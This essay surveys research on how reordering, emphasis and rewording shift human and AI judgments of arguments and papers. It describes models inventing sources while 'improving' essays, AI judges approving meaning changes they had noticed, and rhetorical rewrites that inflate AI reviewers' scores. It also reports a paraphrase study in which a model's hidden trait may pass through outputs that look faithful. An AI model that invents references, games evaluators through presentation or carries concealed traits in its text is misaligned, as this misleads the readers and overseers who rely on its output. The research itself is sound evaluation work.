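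GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on 220 problems of this kind fell from 94.1% to 85.0% after reordering. The drop overstates the effect of an ordinary reordering because, to help with the rewriting, Chen and colleagues used a program that tried different orders until one made a model fail, and they adopted that order if it left the answer unchanged. They also made small edits to the wording. They had to leave out problems in which no other order kept the same answer, such as those that narrate a series of events, which shows that reordering does not always preserve content.

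Later results are more favourable to the models, though they come from a slightly different test. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses problems that describe a line of up to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Also rewriting "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. But the original statements were already in random order, so the reshuffling test compared one random order with another. The question can also be answered without following the chain, because a single statement about the person at one end is enough to tell which end it is.

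The same experiment directly measured how much work a rewording adds. Jiang and Zhai let GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, reason at length before answering. At its highest setting, it correctly answered 99.9% of the original problems and 99.4% of the rewritten and reshuffled ones, but its reasoning averaged 2,052 tokens (the short units of text that models process) for the originals and 3,455 for the new versions. A tester who looked only at the answers would call the two versions equivalent, although the new one took 68% more reasoning. With 2,048 people in the line, the model's accuracy was 94% on the originals and 65% on the new versions, although the researchers had also changed how they presented these longer problems.

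Reordering can also prevent mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave models questions that tempt people into fallacies and found that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most models.

The effect also depends on the task. According to *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models can find the answer in a finished chain of reasoning almost as well when its lines are in random order. But an evaluator has to check that each line follows from the ones before it, which isn't necessary for finding the answer.

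A model that evaluates arguments well may have to keep track of where each premise is to give the same answer in every order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found signs of this in 16 small models. Each model had to follow a chain such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 through a list that also contained irrelevant entries, and saw every problem in 50 orders. The models that answered more accurately also had internal states that differed more clearly from one order to another. The rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.86, depending on the version of the task, but in the hardest version it became inconclusive once Tao controlled for model size.

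### Why order can matter to a limited reader

In Shannon's theory of information, order can't matter. If a reader learns *X* and then *Y*, the total uncertainty removed is the same as for a reader who learns *Y* and then *X*:

H(*X*) + H(*Y* | *X*) = H(*Y*) + H(*X* | *Y*)

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proved that this equality can fail for a reader with limited computing power. They consider only programs whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, and choose the one that best balances being short with predicting the text well. The uncertainty this program leaves is the time-bounded entropy, H_Poly. The idea is close to usable information, except that the limit is on the reader's time.

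The proof uses a one-way permutation, a function *f* that turns each string of zeros and ones into a different string of the same length. It is quick to compute, but no fast program can reverse it except in a negligible share of cases. Let *X* be a random string of length *n*, and let *Y* = *f*(*X*). Then:

H_Poly(*Y*) + H_Poly(*X* | *Y*) > H_Poly(*X*) + H_Poly(*Y* | *X*) + ω(log *n*)

The last term stands for an amount that grows faster than the logarithm of *n*. In plain terms:

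1. A reader who sees *X* first can't predict it, because it is random. The reader can then compute *Y*, which brings almost no further surprise.
2. A reader who sees *Y* first can't predict it either, because it also looks random. *Y* completely determines *X*, but this reader can't work *X* out, so *X* is a surprise too.

For Shannon's reader, who can reverse any function, the total is *n* bits in both directions. The theorem assumes that one-way permutations exist. Nobody has proved this, although much of cryptography depends on such functions.

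Finzi and colleagues then looked for the same asymmetry by training models on records of online chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position followed by the moves. Working out the position from the moves only requires applying the rules, but working out the moves from the position requires reconstructing the game. Given enough computing power, the second format was harder for the models to predict, but they picked up more structure from it, by the researchers' measure. The students who learned more from a less connected biology text may have benefited in a similar way.

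The theorem applies less directly to an evaluator who can reread. Suppose an argument includes the equation 17 × 23 = 391. Multiplying 17 by 23 is easier than factoring 391, but a reader who has the whole equation can check it by multiplying, whichever side came first. The asymmetry matters most to someone who has to respond before seeing the whole argument, such as a listener, or a reader who decides halfway through.

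### Proofs from the top down

Mathematical proofs are usually written so that each line depends only on earlier ones. The mathematics educator Uri Leron argued in 1983 that this order hides the proof's plan, and proposed arranging proofs in levels. The top level gives the main idea, lower levels supply the details, and a passage between levels may explain why the proof proceeds as it does.

One of Leron's examples is a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The usual version begins by showing that if two numbers both leave a remainder of 1, so does their product. The reader can't tell why this matters until near the end. Leron's version begins with the plan, which is to assume there are only finitely many such primes and then construct a number that must have another one as a factor. It proves the fact about products last.

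Leron wrote that he knew of no way to prove or disprove the merits of his method, but later writers recommended it and one cited it as an established improvement. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested the method on 300 mathematics students from leading American departments. Each student read one of two proofs in one of the layouts, then answered questions without looking back at the proof. The "calculus proof" in this table shows that an equation has no solution other than zero.

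| Question | Usual layout | Leron's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary (calculus proof) | 63% | 76% |
| Choose the better summary (prime proof) | 67% | 74% |
| Say how the proof used one of its claims (prime proof) | 54% | 40% |
| Apply the proof to an example (prime proof) | 91% | 63% |

Only two of the nine questions across both proofs showed statistically significant differences. Students summarized the calculus proof better with Leron's layout, and they used an example better with the usual one. This evidence is thin, but it fits how the layouts differ. Leron's begins with a summary, while the usual layout gives a procedure that a student can follow step by step with actual numbers.

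The researchers also interviewed 18 students, and 14 complained that Leron's layout "jumped around". Several had to keep going back to earlier parts because they had forgotten them. The summary seemed to help mainly when students already knew the method it described. In the larger group, students rated their own understanding about equally highly with either layout, even though their answers differed.

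This test varied more than order, since Leron's version of the prime proof also explains how one might come up with the number it constructs. But both layouts prove the same theorem by the same steps, and a tester who asked for a summary would probably prefer a different layout than a tester who asked for a worked example.

### Moral cases in a different order

Reordering a proof or puzzle can help readers work something out. The effect of order on moral judgments is much harder to explain this way. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the "push" case, someone can stop it only by pushing a man into its path.

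Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found that the order of such cases influenced professional philosophers about as much as it influenced other people. Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. For half of the participants, it replaced the push case with a "drop" case, in which a lever drops the man into the trolley's path.

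Participants judged diverting the trolley more harshly when they saw the push case first. When the switch case came first, 24% rated switching and pushing as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when the push case came first. Again, the order affected philosophers about as much as other academics. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who gave both of their cases the same rating rose from 26% to 56% with the change in order.

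Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the other participants on the trolley cases, but order influenced them just as much.

The push case can hardly have taught the philosophers anything new about the switch case, since 77% of them already knew about trolley problems and the moral principle associated with them. Those who claimed expertise or said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by the order. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) did find a one-sided pattern that might fit the idea that the push case teaches people something, perhaps by making them think harder about the person who dies: judgments shifted only for actions that people normally accept, and only after a case they normally reject.

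The doctrine of double effect holds that causing harm as a means to a good end is worse than causing it as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the switch case first, compared with 46% after seeing the push case first. Everyone had seen all the cases by then, so the difference could not have come from missing information. But the follow-up did not reproduce this result, as 59% endorsed the doctrine when the switch case came first and 62% when it came second. The effect of order on judgments of the cases is therefore much better established than its effect on endorsement of principles.

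Horne and Livengood (2017) argue in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that sensitivity to order can't by itself make judgments unreliable, because memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning are all sensitive to it in some sense. This is a fair objection to dismissing philosophers' judgments altogether, but the order of two familiar cases is still not a reason to judge either of them differently.

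Framing may affect some judgments less than others. Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, asked people whether a death counts against an action and whether saving lives counts in its favour, rather than whether the action was permissible. He concluded that anyone who thinks framing seriously distorts these judgments now has to provide the evidence. Besides asking evaluators for a verdict, a tester could ask which premises count for or against the conclusion.

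### Emphasis as a choice of what to notice

Order can emphasise part of a text, as can stress, italics, headings and sentence structure. Each draws the reader's attention to that part and leaves less for the rest.

Linguists use the word focus for the part of a sentence that answers the question at issue. Speakers usually mark it by stressing a word, and writers sometimes use italics. This normally leaves the facts alone, but not always:

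- The clinic only retests *women* who test positive.
- The clinic only retests women who test *positive*.

"The clinic only retests *women* who test positive" is false if the clinic also retests men who test positive. "The clinic only retests women who test *positive*" is false if it also retests women who test negative. A rewriter who removed the italics as mere formatting could erase the difference between the two claims.

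Writers also tend to put what the reader already knows at the start of a sentence and what is new at the end. "The disease affects one person in 100" presents the disease as known and the figure as new. A writer can present even a disputed claim as known. "It is the rarity of the disease that makes most positive results wrong" explains why most positive results are wrong without any argument that they are. A doctor who would challenge that claim if it were stated on its own might let it pass here.

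Headings affect how people read a whole section by giving them a question to keep in mind. A reader will probably look for the 90% under "Accuracy of the test", but for a reason to agree under "Why most positive results are wrong". Such guidance may help readers less than writers hope. Fuller and colleagues describe an experiment with "e-proofs", which highlight the logical connections between parts of a proof on screen. Students who read an e-proof did no better on later tests than students who read the same proof as ordinary text.

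### When emphasis guides and when it hides

Every argument emphasises some points more than others, so emphasis alone can't show that an argument is manipulative. A more useful test is whether the emphasis draws readers to the parts on which someone who gave the whole argument full attention would base a verdict. If it does, it guides them. Emphasis hides something when it leads readers to overlook a point that would bring the fully attentive reader to a different verdict.

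A tester can find which numbers in an argument matter by changing them one at a time. In the screening argument, even if the test detected every ill person, someone who tests positive would have only about a 10% chance of being ill. But if one person in five had the disease, the chance would be 71%, and if the test wrongly flagged only 0.5% of healthy people, it would be about 65%. The conclusion that most people who test positive are healthy therefore depends heavily on the base rate and the false positive rate, and hardly at all on the detection rate. Printing "one person in 100" in bold helps the reader notice the base rate, while printing "detects 90%" in bold would probably draw attention away from it.

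The criterion is harder to apply when an author puts the arithmetic in bold and the harm of waiting in a footnote. The bold type helps doctors who would otherwise get the arithmetic wrong. But if the disease progresses within days, the footnote would lead an attentive reader to reject the recommendation to wait, and the bold type hides that weakness. If the disease progresses over years, the footnote would change nothing and the emphasis is harmless. The tester therefore has to apply the criterion to each claim separately.

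Another author might put "misses one ill person in ten" in bold. This is true, but it has no bearing on how many of the people who test positive are healthy, because the people the test misses don't test positive. The emphasis may still make a doctor distrust the test and agree that treatment should wait. If waiting is the right policy, an attentive reader would reach the same verdict, so the emphasis hides nothing that would overturn it. But it doesn't guide the doctor either, because it leads to the right verdict for a bad reason. The criterion can classify this case correctly only if the tester asks evaluators for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

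Attentive readers are also hard to find. Order still influenced philosophers who were told to reflect, so a tester can't assume that telling people to reflect would stop emphasis from influencing them. A tester can avoid this problem with the screening argument's arithmetic by changing the figures one at a time. This helps less with an argument whose premises have no numbers, or with a research paper that a rewriter has changed to stress some of its evidence more.

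## Experiments that change the wording and try to keep the content

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI reviewers' scores change when a rewriter stresses a research paper's evidence more, or states its claims more boldly, without changing the experiments it reports. It is the largest of several studies that change how an argument reads while trying to keep its content fixed. The results are informative only to the extent that the content stayed fixed, so it matters what the rewriter changed in each study.

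### Research papers rewritten in opposite directions

Li and colleagues took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, choosing 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed anything that identified the authors. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote each paper along six dimensions, one at a time. For each dimension, the models rewrote the original separately in two opposite directions. This gave 120 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 2,880 rewrites. Another 1,200 combined the favourable directions of all six dimensions, some over several rounds, for a total of 4,080.

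Five AI reviewers rated the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10, once with standard instructions and once with stricter ones. The table gives the average change from the original's score for rewrites that altered one dimension.

| What the rewriter changed | First direction | Opposite direction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (prominent or cautious) | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty claims (confident or tentative) | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
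| Scope (broad or narrow) | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions (signposted or blended in) | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style (formal or plain) | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and sentences (complex or simple) | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is the most informative. Low original scores tended to rise after any rewriting and high ones to fall, partly because an unusually high or low score is likely to be followed by a more typical one. This drift affects both directions of rewriting, so it largely cancels in the gap between them.

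Gaps of half a point are small, but they matter near the borderline. Li and colleagues counted a rating of 6 or more as a weak acceptance. The share of reviews that reached it was 13 percentage points higher when the evidence was presented prominently than when it was presented cautiously, and the corresponding differences were 12 percentage points for novelty and 9 for scope. Chance is unlikely to explain the average effects, which differed by only 0.04 rating points when GPT-5 mini reviewed the same papers three times instead of once.

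It is less clear that the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to preserve the methods, reported values and findings, and used a program to check that citations, equations, code and similar elements were intact. But the rewriters did not have to keep the meaning of each sentence, and they could change captions, transitions and the interpretation of results. A paper could therefore keep all its data and still make a different claim about them.

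### Why evidence and novelty moved the scores

Li and colleagues told the rewriters to add qualifiers and "softer claim verbs" to produce the tentative version of a paper's novelty claims. In the screening argument, this instruction might change "most people who test positive are healthy" to "these figures suggest that many people who test positive may be healthy". The figures are the same, but the second claim is weaker, so someone could reasonably accept it and reject the first.

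The vocabulary rewrites were not allowed to do this. They might produce "the majority of individuals who receive a positive result do not have the disease", which is more formal but makes an equally strong claim. They still changed a lot of text, because the rewriters had to rework every substantial paragraph whichever dimension they were changing. The number of altered words therefore can't explain why vocabulary mattered so little.

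The reviewers' form also helps explain the ranking. It defined a paper's contribution partly by its novelty, significance and generality, and it listed "narrow scope" as a typical reason for a score just below acceptance. A reviewer who gave a lower score to a paper because it presented its results as narrower was following the form. Vocabulary was relevant under the form only if it made a paper hard to understand.

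Evidence framing is the hardest dimension to interpret because its instructions combined several changes. For the favourable version, the rewriters had to emphasise margins and practical significance, but also make clearer which methods, baselines and datasets each result compared. A reviewer who previously couldn't tell what a table showed may have had good reason to raise the score. The overall gap of 0.59 doesn't separate the effect of this added clarity from that of more flattering claims.

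Li and colleagues suspect that AI reviewers treat confident writing as a sign of merit and may penalise authors for being properly cautious. But the reviewers may have been justified, because they didn't know that a machine had added the hedges. Authors usually know the weaknesses of their own work, so a hedge can be evidence that something is wrong, just as "misses 10%" can be evidence about a test.

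That defence is harder to apply to the soundness scores, which the form defined mainly by how well the evidence supported the main claims. A weaker claim needs less support, so the same experiments should support the tentative version at least as well. Yet the gaps for novelty and evidence appeared in both the soundness and contribution scores, and less in the presentation scores. At least part of the effect therefore looks like a mistake, unless the hedges made the reviewers suspect hidden problems.

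The stricter instructions told reviewers to demand concrete evidence for a high rating and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but presentation still affected them. The gap for evidence framing grew from 0.46 to 0.72, and the gap for novelty grew from 0.47 to 0.61. Perhaps reviewers looking for concrete evidence respond more when a paper displays it prominently. The pattern varied between reviewers, and Li and colleagues conclude only that strictness has no consistent influence on sensitivity to rewriting.

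### What models change when they improve an argument

Li and colleagues gave their rewriters detailed limits, but Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, studied what happens when someone simply asks a language model to improve an argument. They compared student essays and very short argumentative texts in English and German with their rewritten versions on 57 measures, from word length to tone.

The models shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average and lengthened the very short texts by about 40%. They chose longer words and often merged sentences. They also moved the tone of the English texts towards neutral, mostly by making positive passages less positive. In rewrites by Llama 3.1, the largest model in the study, a classifier labelled 2.5 to 8.9 fewer sentences per essay as premises. Two premises merged into one sentence count only once, so it is unclear how many reasons disappeared.

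Huber and Niklaus also read a sample of ten texts from each collection. When an essay cited sources, Llama 3.1 sometimes invented additional ones. This changed the content for the worse, because a reference is a reason to believe a claim. The model also left real weaknesses in place. One essay asserted that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs, and the model neither explained nor removed the claim.

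Language models that Huber and Niklaus asked to rate the texts found the new versions more persuasive and coherent. Two human raters, who did not know which version was which, preferred the new version 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only 66% of the texts. We cannot tell whether they liked the shorter sentences, the added headings or something else. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the meaning did not change, but that conclusion rests mainly on automatic measures and a small manual sample, and the invented references count against it.

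Asking a model to improve an argument is therefore a poor way to get a neutral rewording. The instruction didn't require the models to preserve the content, and a reader who preferred the result might have been responding to a made-up source.

### Raising and lowering the emotion

Emotion seems more promising to vary, since a rewriter can apparently make a text calmer without changing its claims. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o do this with arguments from British and German parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a German collection written for research.

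They avoided asking readers to compare an argument with its own calmer version, because readers might then answer according to whether they think emotion *ought* to count. Instead they worked with pairs of different arguments for the same position, one emotional and one not:

1. Readers said which of the two original arguments was more convincing, or that they were equal.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the unemotional one to be more emotional.
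3. Readers compared the pair again with the first argument rewritten, with the second rewritten, and with both rewritten.
4. Chen and Eger recorded whether the preference had stayed the same, moved towards the argument that had gained emotion relative to the other, or moved away from it.

There were 250 such pairs, and five people judged each one. Between 54% and 62% of judgments stayed the same, depending on the collection. In the parliamentary debates, shifts towards the more emotional argument outnumbered shifts away from it by about 8 percentage points. On the debate portal the two were about equal, at 18% each. In the German research collection more judgments moved away from the emotional argument (30%) than towards it (14%). Chen and Eger suggest that many topics in that collection, which include health, law and finance, need factual evidence.

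Emotion does not necessarily account for all of the other 38% to 46% of judgments, because some readers would have changed their answers on seeing the same pair again. Readers also disagreed often, with all five giving the same answer for at most 16% of the comparisons. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often, so the difference between the number of shifts in each direction is a better measure of emotion's effect. That difference can still understate the effect, because emotion may help some arguments and harm others in the same collection. A reader who became less sure but still preferred the same argument also counted as unaffected.

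Chen and Eger did ask people whether the rewrites kept the original content. Three people each rated how similar a sample of 50 rewrites were to the originals, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. A 5 meant that only style or tone had changed, and a 4 meant that the claims were the same but minor details differed.

Those details could matter in the debates about refugees and war. Suppose a speaker argues for more shelters because "families with small children are sleeping in the rain". The facts that make this sentence upsetting are also the reason to build shelters. A calmer version such as "current accommodation is insufficient" omits the children and the rain, which weakens the argument. A rewriter can remove "heartbreaking" from such a speech without losing a reason, but may not be able to remove much more.

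Eleven language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, kept their preferences about as often as people did, roughly 48% to 68% of the time. They were much worse at predicting which arguments people would find more convincing with more or less emotion, scoring only slightly above chance at best. A model can therefore seem as sensitive to emotion as people are, even when emotion affects its judgment of different arguments.

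### Repeating a claim in other words

Writers often keep a sentence and add a second version of it. In an experiment by Younis, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrasing is not arguing, but it is still persuasive*, readers saw statements based on political debates, such as the claim that drones allow "extremely discriminate strikes on an opponent". One of four kinds of sentence followed:

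- a narrower rephrase, saying that the technology can hit hostile vehicles more precisely than ever before
- a broader rephrase, saying that it allows more precise warfare than ever before
- a neutral sentence, remarking that this is what can be said about such weapons at this point
- a new reason, saying that investment in drones would benefit industry

Three groups of readers, of 180, 179 and 93 people, rated how persuasive the statement was, how trustworthy the speaker seemed and how similar the two sentences were in content. These are the averages on scales from 0 to 100:

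| Second sentence | Persuasive | Trustworthy | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower rephrase | 49.2 | 53.8 | 67.1 |
| Broader rephrase | 47.2 | 52.1 | 70.7 |
| Neutral sentence | 47.0 | 51.4 | 30.2 |
| New reason | 50.8 | 51.1 | 33.5 |

The narrower rephrase was about two points more persuasive than the neutral sentence. The difference was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor did not clearly favour an effect over no effect. There was stronger evidence that the narrower rephrase made the speaker seem more trustworthy. The broader rephrase did not increase persuasiveness or trust. Younis and colleagues suggest that a narrower rephrase works like an argument but readers don't recognise it as one, so they are less on their guard, though they say this needs further research.

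A simpler explanation is that the narrower rephrase added new content. Readers rated it as similar to the first sentence but far from identical, and the sentence about drones adds a kind of target and a comparison with earlier weapons. The problem is more obvious in an earlier experiment that Younis and colleagues describe, which followed "It's disgraceful to behave in such a way" with "This country also thinks it's disgraceful", an appeal to public opinion. The neutral sentences may also have made the statements they accompanied worse, since most readers would find a remark about what can be said at this point rather empty.

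Repetition can be useful even when it adds no new facts. After claiming that most people who test positive are healthy, an author could add that about 89 of every 98 of them don't have the disease. This follows from the figures already given, but it gives readers a specific number to check. If it persuades more doctors, that doesn't have to mean they were tricked.

### A plea that changed more than its tone

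In the studies so far, verdicts generally changed when the claims changed. An experiment with legal argument fits this pattern less well. In 2016 the Dutch Olympic committee sent the gymnast Yuri van Gelder home from Rio before his final because he had gone out drinking and missed training. He sued to get his place back and lost. For *Linguistic choices and argumentative effects*, Van Leeuwen, De Mulder and den Hollander (2026) took passages from both lawyers' notes and wrote a second version of each, in language that favoured the lawyer's side less.

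Each of 209 Dutch speakers received one of the four texts and rated, from 0 to 10, how reprehensible Van Gelder's behaviour was, how responsible he was for missing the final, and how fair the judge's decision was.

| | Van Gelder's lawyer, original | Van Gelder's lawyer, toned down | Committee's lawyer, original | Committee's lawyer, toned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprehensible | 6.48 | 6.44 | 7.46 | 7.32 |
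| Responsible | 7.82 | 7.71 | 8.37 | 8.40 |
| Fair decision | 6.14 | 6.12 | 7.80 | 7.30 |

Toning down the language had no statistically significant effect on any rating, but the choice of lawyer did. Readers of the committee's original plea found the behaviour more reprehensible and the decision fairer than readers of the other original plea. The difference in responsibility fell just short of significance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues added this comparison after the main results were negative. They attribute the difference to the lawyers' choice of topics, but the two original pleas also used opposite kinds of slanted language. The toned-down versions offer a better comparison. The gap between them is nearly as large as the gap between the originals for reprehensibility (0.88 points against 0.98) and somewhat smaller for fairness (1.18 against 1.66), so the choice of topics probably did matter.

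At first sight this is good news for the rewording test, because the wording changed and the verdicts didn't. But the published texts show that the content changed as well. These are some of the differences in the plea for Van Gelder, in van Leeuwen and colleagues' English translation:

| Original | Toned down |
|---|---|
| He was given a beer a few times | He drank beer a few times |
| He sleeps the entire morning | He stays in bed until halfway through the afternoon |
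| The scheduled training | The mandatory training |
| He is put on the plane under escort | He takes the plane back |

The first change is almost purely one of presentation, although a man who was given a beer hasn't necessarily drunk it. The others alter the facts. A scheduled training session may be optional, and someone who sleeps all morning may be up by noon. The toned-down version also leaves out the escort. The translators warn that English cannot convey every nuance of the Dutch, but the difference between "scheduled" and "mandatory" is too large to count as a nuance.

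One change even helps Van Gelder. The original says nobody had warned him that drinking would get him sent home "immediately, without any delay", which leaves open whether someone had warned him that he might be sent home eventually. The toned-down version omits those words, so it says nobody had warned him that drinking would get him sent home at all, which is a better excuse. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think it unlikely that their changes cancelled each other out, but this one did work in the opposite direction from the rest.

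The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each group had just over 50 people, and given the spread of their answers, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two versions of Van Gelder's plea is roughly 0.8 points for reprehensibility and 1 point for fairness. Most participants had also already heard of the case, which the Dutch media had covered widely. Someone who already knows that the training was compulsory learns nothing from the word "mandatory", just as people who knew basketball learned less from how a player's record was described.

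### Do effects grow with changes to the claims?

The ranking in the conference papers suggests that rewording has more effect the closer it comes to changing how strong or broad a claim is. The three kinds of rewrite that touched the claims directly produced gaps between 0.43 and 0.59, and the other three produced gaps of 0.14 or less.

A rival explanation is that reviewers respond to anything their form asks about. The rewrites that signposted a paper's contributions drew attention to something reviewers had to score, but they weren't supposed to make any claim stronger. If the form alone were responsible, these rewrites should have had a large effect. The gap was only 0.14, which favours the explanation based on claims.

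The gap for evidence framing also differed between the two rewriters. Averaged over both sets of review instructions, it was 0.77 when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and 0.41 when GPT-5.5 did. The gaps for vocabulary were −0.06 and 0.08, so Opus 4.8 did not get larger effects from every kind of rewriting. It may have changed the claims more than GPT-5.5 did. Readers could test this by rating the strength of each claim without seeing the scores. Comparing their ratings with the scores would also show whether the papers whose claims changed most had the largest changes in score.

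Other results fit less well. Scope rewrites directly target the breadth of a claim, yet they had a smaller effect than evidence framing, which was supposed to leave the findings unchanged. Younis and colleagues found that broader rephrases, which changed the scope of a claim, persuaded nobody, while narrower ones may have helped. In the conference papers, narrower claims lowered the scores. These last two results may not conflict, because a narrower rephrase adds detail to a claim that is still there, whereas the rewritten papers no longer made the broader claim.

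Van Gelder's case is the most direct counterexample. "Mandatory" is a stronger word than "scheduled", but it had no detectable effect. A large enough sample might reveal one, but the claim may also not have mattered much to the verdict. A reader who thinks that an athlete shouldn't go out drinking before an Olympic final will condemn him whether or not the training was compulsory. Similarly, a much stronger claim about the detection rate in the screening argument would barely affect the conclusion.

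A better version of the explanation is therefore that rewording has most effect when it alters a claim that the verdict depends on and that the reader cannot otherwise check. This fits the conference papers, whose reviewers had to rely largely on what the authors wrote about novelty and significance. It also fits the court case, where readers already knew much of the story. But the studies differ in many other ways, including whether people or AI models gave the verdicts, so the fit is only suggestive.

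The tiny gap for vocabulary is an average over 120 papers, and individual scores moved in both directions, so it does not show that such rewrites are safe for a test of a single argument. When GPT-5.5 made the vocabulary more complex, GPT-5 mini on average lowered its ratings of papers it had originally scored 8 or more by 0.69 points and raised its ratings of those it had scored 6 by 0.25. Any second review would produce some of this change, but a tester with only one paper and one changed score could not tell how much of the change to attribute to the rewrite.

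## Who or what can certify that a rewording is neutral

Any experiment that rewords an argument needs a content check, a human or automatic procedure for deciding whether the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues had a program check the citations and equations in their rewritten conference papers, while Chen and Eger asked three people to rate a sample of their rewrites. Mistakes in the content check carry over into the experiment's results.

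To decide whether a rewording is neutral, a tester could rely on a program, independent raters, the evaluator, or people on opposing sides of the question. A neutral rewording also must not give the evaluator any new reason or pressure to change the verdict, and most content checks don't test for this.

### Automatic checks

The easiest check is to measure how similar two texts are. A program turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, then compares the lists. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to reworded instructions for AI judges. Similarity averaged 0.93, well above the 0.80 that researchers commonly treat as high. But the score hardly predicted whether a judge would give the same ratings under two instructions (the correlation was −0.11, which could be chance). Most pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.95,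 a range too narrow to do much to separate good rewordings from bad ones.

Such weaknesses were known by 2020, when John Morris and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are texts altered slightly to make a language model answer wrongly. An example reveals a flaw in the model only if the alteration kept the meaning. According to *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), Morris and colleagues showed that loose limits on how much the meaning could change let researchers count examples whose meaning had changed.

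Kaliutau tested a newer kind of content check, in which an AI model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. He took 80 short English passages and planted one change in each. Forty changed how certain or necessary something was, 29 changed how often or how widely it held, and 11 changed how precisely it was stated. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the original but contradict the rewording. More generally, one can look for lost content by searching for a situation that the original allows and the rewording rules out.

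Four AI judges compared each original with an altered passage under three conditions:

1. The passage contained the planted change and was otherwise identical to the original.
2. Another model had also reworded the rest of the passage, while copying the changed sentence exactly.
3. The judge saw the same reworded passage, with a checklist that told it to compare factual claims, qualifications, negations, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causes.

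The judges should have rejected the altered passage every time. The table shows how often they approved it, out of the usable answers.

| Judge | Change alone | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

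Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewording the rest of the text raised false approvals by 23.3 percentage points (GLM) to 60.0 points (DeepSeek). No judge approved a change shown on its own but rejected it in the reworded passage. The checklist lowered false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points.

Some judges noticed the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected a passage that changed "we often mistake familiarity for understanding" to "we always mistake familiarity for understanding", but it approved the same change and called it minor when the rest of the passage was different too. In 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals, the stated reason contained both the old word and the new one. The basic instruction was only to judge whether a passage preserved the meaning, so each judge had to choose between a strict and a loose standard, while the checklist specified which to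 use. Gemma's reasons never contained both words, so it may have overlooked the changes.

An assistant who didn't know the verdicts reviewed 24 of the reworded passages and found a possible change of meaning, beyond the planted one, in 20. In most cases this makes approval look worse, since the judge accepted two changes instead of one. But in one passage, the sentence after the planted "always" gave an exception to it, which made approval easier to defend. None of the four judges is among the strongest current models, and a stronger one might catch more.

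The test was easy to pass with the checklist, which named the kinds of change that Kaliutau had planted. A judge could also have scored perfectly by rejecting every reworded passage, because none was meant to be approved. The only acceptable passages were copies of the original with a heading added. GLM approved 74 of 78 of these without the checklist and 69 of 77 with it, a small difference that may mean the checklist made GLM too strict. Kaliutau recommends adding valid paraphrases to find out how many a judge using the checklist would reject.

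Even a perfect judge using this checklist would miss some changes that matter to the rewording test. It should approve a change from percentages to counts, apart from the rounding, or from "detects 90%" to "misses 10%", because neither change rules out a situation that the original allowed. But either change can give a reader a good reason to judge differently.

### What a faithful paraphrase can still carry

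A program that checks sentences one at a time can't detect a pattern that appears only across thousands of them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found evidence of such patterns in paraphrases by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers instructed the model to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less or contained dolphin-related words. A third model rechecked a sample of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%.

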